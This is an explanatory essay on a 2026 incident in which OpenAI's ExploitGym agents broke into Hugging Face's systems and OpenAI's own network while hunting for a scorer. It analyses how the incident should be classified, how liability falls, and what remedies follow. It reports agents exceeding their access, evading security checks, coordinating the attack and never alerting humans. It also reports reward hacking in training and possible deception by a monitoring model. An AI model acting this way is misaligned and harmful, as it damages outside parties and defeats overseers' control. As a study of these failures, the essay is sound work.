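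Impossible tasks were an important cause. No model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out the flags by a method the test did not allow. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked.

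METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Getting access to the scorer or information about it was a reason for 97 of them, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts was a reason for 89. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but since most agents gave both reasons, the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

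OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### One event under five rules

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had a system involved, and most rules give a different answer depending on which system one asks about.

| Rule | Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Security, if an agent can be an adversary | Safety, since OpenAI intended no harm |
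| Direction of harm | Security | Safety |
| Microsoft and Harvard list | No good match | Reward hacking |
| International AI Safety Report | Cyberattack, under malicious use | Loss of control, under malfunctions |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Not covered | Not covered |

The direction rule works best here because each company can use it to tell which of its own duties it failed to meet. OpenAI had a safety failure because its system damaged an outside party, and Hugging Face had a security failure because an outside system damaged its own.

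But the rule is harder to apply to OpenAI's own computers, which the agents also broke into. If "the system" means the model, this is a safety problem, because the model harmed its surroundings. If it means OpenAI's whole research network, this is a security problem, because the agents entered parts of the network they had no right to enter, as a dishonest employee might.

Qi and colleagues, who use the direction rule, also count a failure as a security problem only if it involves a malicious outsider. Read strictly, their definition implies that Hugging Face had no security problem, even though someone else's software stole its passwords. Few security engineers would accept that, so it seems better to drop malice from the definition, at least for the victim.

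Sorting by intent requires deciding whether an agent can intend anything. Lin and colleagues look for an adversary who acts on purpose, and the agents' transcripts contain plans, assignments and reasons. The MIT AI Risk Repository avoids this question by counting any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional and allowing the AI to be the cause. Under those definitions, the break-in would be intentional and caused by AI. That describes it fairly well but doesn't settle whether a safety team or a security team should respond.

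Reward hacking is an unintentional failure on the Microsoft and Harvard list, and OpenAI uses the same term for what its agents did. (Strictly, the agents were pursuing a score, not a reward, because an evaluation measures a model without training it.) OpenAI also writes that finding messages from other agents put the models in conditions they did not normally meet in training. The list has a separate entry for this kind of failure, called distribution shift.

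NIST's taxonomy leaves out both ordinary break-ins and failures without an attacker, so it does not cover the event as either one. Its closest category is prompt injection. The agents read messages in a place where they did not expect instructions, and the messages drew them away from their tasks. These messages came from other agents, many of them copies of the same model, rather than from an attacker as in an ordinary prompt injection.

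### What those involved called it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "intrusion" by an "attacker". The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. At the time, it thought someone might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. The technical repairs would have made sense whoever was responsible, and only the police report depended on there being a criminal to find.

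A safety measure also hindered the security work. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. In this case they hindered only the investigator, because OpenAI had switched off some of its own safeguards for the test.

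OpenAI, which had lost control of the agents that stole from Hugging Face, published its first announcement under the heading "Security" (OpenAI, 2026). It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, spoke instead of AI safety and argued that companies would achieve it only by working in the open.

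By August, OpenAI had drawn lessons from the intrusion for both security and alignment, with a chapter on each in its technical report. OpenAI concedes in the report that the behaviour of agents does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

METR treats the break-in as a "misalignment incident". In a separate post about its own security, METR (2026) covers outsiders who tried to get into its systems, "not AI agents hacking in our evaluations". In March 2026 an outsider stole a key to METR's account with an AI developer and used credits worth about $600,000. In May other attackers probed METR's systems, relying heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR counts the May attack as a security incident although agents did much of the work, so its distinction between security and misalignment incidents depends on whether a person was using the agents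 to attack.

State governments used other labels. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over what he called a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

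This choice of words matters for liability. Qi and colleagues thought that a developer who follows best practice might escape liability when a user deliberately gets past the safeguards, but no user did so in July. OpenAI might seem less responsible if people saw the agents as independent wrongdoers, and California's wording rules that out. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He called the problem "misaligned model activity" and said that OpenAI had been working with the attorney general's office to share information.

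### What each label suggests doing

| Label | Remedy it suggests | What OpenAI said it was doing by August |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Fix flaws, limit access, isolate systems | Cutting outbound network access, running risky code in separate virtual machines, attacking its own defences with AI |
| Reward hacking or misalignment | Change the tasks, the rewards and the training | Training models on the risks of unauthorised access, discouraging cheating during training, setting thresholds for intervening |
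| Loss of oversight | Watch the agents and be ready to stop them | Monitoring models' written reasoning, paging staff around the clock, building tools to halt evaluations |
| Unlawful business practice | Court orders and penalties | No matching step in its August report |

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question. The last row differs from the others because a court would decide, and it could order any of the measures listed above.

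Earlier events at OpenAI show why security fixes alone may not be enough. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. Responders found signs of a break-in, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they had found. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

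Those repairs were a standard response to a security incident and might have discouraged a human intruder for a while. But OpenAI then started tens of thousands of new agents, many of them with impossible tasks, so the cause of the behaviour remained. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its "AI Safety Incident Response Plan" and specifying which safety and security teams must take part.

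OpenAI's plan does not specifically mention the impossible tasks, although removing them from the test looks like one of the easier remedies. However, it can be hard to establish that a task is impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% of tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests.

Changing the agents' behaviour would not be enough by itself either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. Suppose that 1% of agents would otherwise try to break out and that OpenAI runs 30,000 of them. The expected number of attempts falls from 300 to 3. If the agents act independently, the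 chance of at least one attempt is still

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

This is a great improvement by the average-case measure. But in July a single agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours, so the worst case depended on whether any agent succeeded. OpenAI has reason to improve both isolation, which limits what one success can lead to, and training, which makes attempts rarer.

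### When optimisation plays the adversary

The incident is an extreme case of a more general problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave and McLean argued that when developers train one model against another that grades it, the training searches for the grader's errors much as an attacker would. If so, adversarial robustness matters even to people who expect no attackers. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar point about the cleaning robot's reward.

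Statistics alone can produce this effect. Suppose that a learned grader gives each answer a score equal to its true quality q plus an error e. Both are normally distributed and independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On typical answers the errors cancel out, so an average-case test would show no bias. Now let training favour the highest-scoring of N answers. If m_N is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected error in the winner's score is

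$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is about 1.1 for ten answers and 2.3 for a thousand. A harder search makes the grader overrate the winner more, but it also raises the winner's true quality by the same amount, so the search is still worthwhile.

The result is much worse if the grader has a serious flaw. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that adds ten points to its score regardless of quality. The chance that at least one answer contains the trick is 1% among ten answers and 63% among a thousand, and an answer with the trick nearly always wins despite its average quality. A tester who checks a hundred typical answers has a 90% chance of never seeing the trick. The same grader can therefore be good enough for a search over a few answers but useless for a search over many. Developers often limit the search by penalising a model for moving too far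 from its starting point during training. This reduces the problem but does not fix the grader.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, without any plan. OpenAI found examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the library, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way of setting one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and again received a reward. Both cheating by finding answers and probing the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

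OpenAI notes that it is hard to say where cheating begins, because a capable agent is supposed to find shortcuts. For example, using an existing library instead of writing a new one is good programming, unless the task is meant to test whether the programmer can write it.

These examples don't show whether the models learned a collection of tricks that happened to work or a general habit of working out what the grader will accept. A trick works only where its particular flaw exists, but a model with the general habit would look for flaws in any new grader.

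Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, studied this question with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in training followed the grader more.

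This is evidence for the general habit, because old tricks would not help a model act on a preference it had only just learned of. It also fits the July incident, in which agents worked hard to satisfy a scorer they had only read about. But the study measured whose preferences a model follows, which is different from whether it exploits a grader's mistakes. The study also used a single training run, and safety training might have changed the result.

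### Search without malice

A security engineer could object that the AI system is not really an "adversary". A human enemy wants something from the victim, hides from the police, waits for a good moment and returns after a defeat. A search process has no interest in the victim and stops once the score is high enough, and its developers can redirect it by changing what they reward. A defence designed for human enemies may therefore cost more than the problem requires.

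Some of the evidence from July supports this view. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. In one case an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset for access, a step many human intruders would have taken. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first dropped the idea.

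Other evidence fits a planning opponent better. One agent coordinated others, sending roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In the transcripts, agents often reasoned about how to get round automated security checks. Many also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. METR's search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

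The agents' cooperation is hard to explain as a search for reward. Several ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this training carried over to the unofficial messages. If so, correcting the grader's errors would not have removed the cooperation, which was the most organised part of the attack.

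The objection is therefore right about malice but weaker about planning. Hugging Face had to defend itself against intruders that plan, whether human or AI, because a stolen password gives the same access to a thief and to an agent looking for a scorer. Malice matters more for what happens afterwards. The police may be able to arrest the person who used METR's credits, whereas OpenAI shut down its research model and can train the next one differently.

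It is harder to know whether such retraining has worked. Developers can test a model on new tasks and count how often it cheats, which is informative if the model has only learned tricks. But a model that works out what its grader wants may behave well wherever it expects a check, so a low count would mean less. METR faced a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts for its investigation, because agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR noticed no lies, but it found some summaries too charitable to the agents and wrote that it could not rule out deliberate deception.
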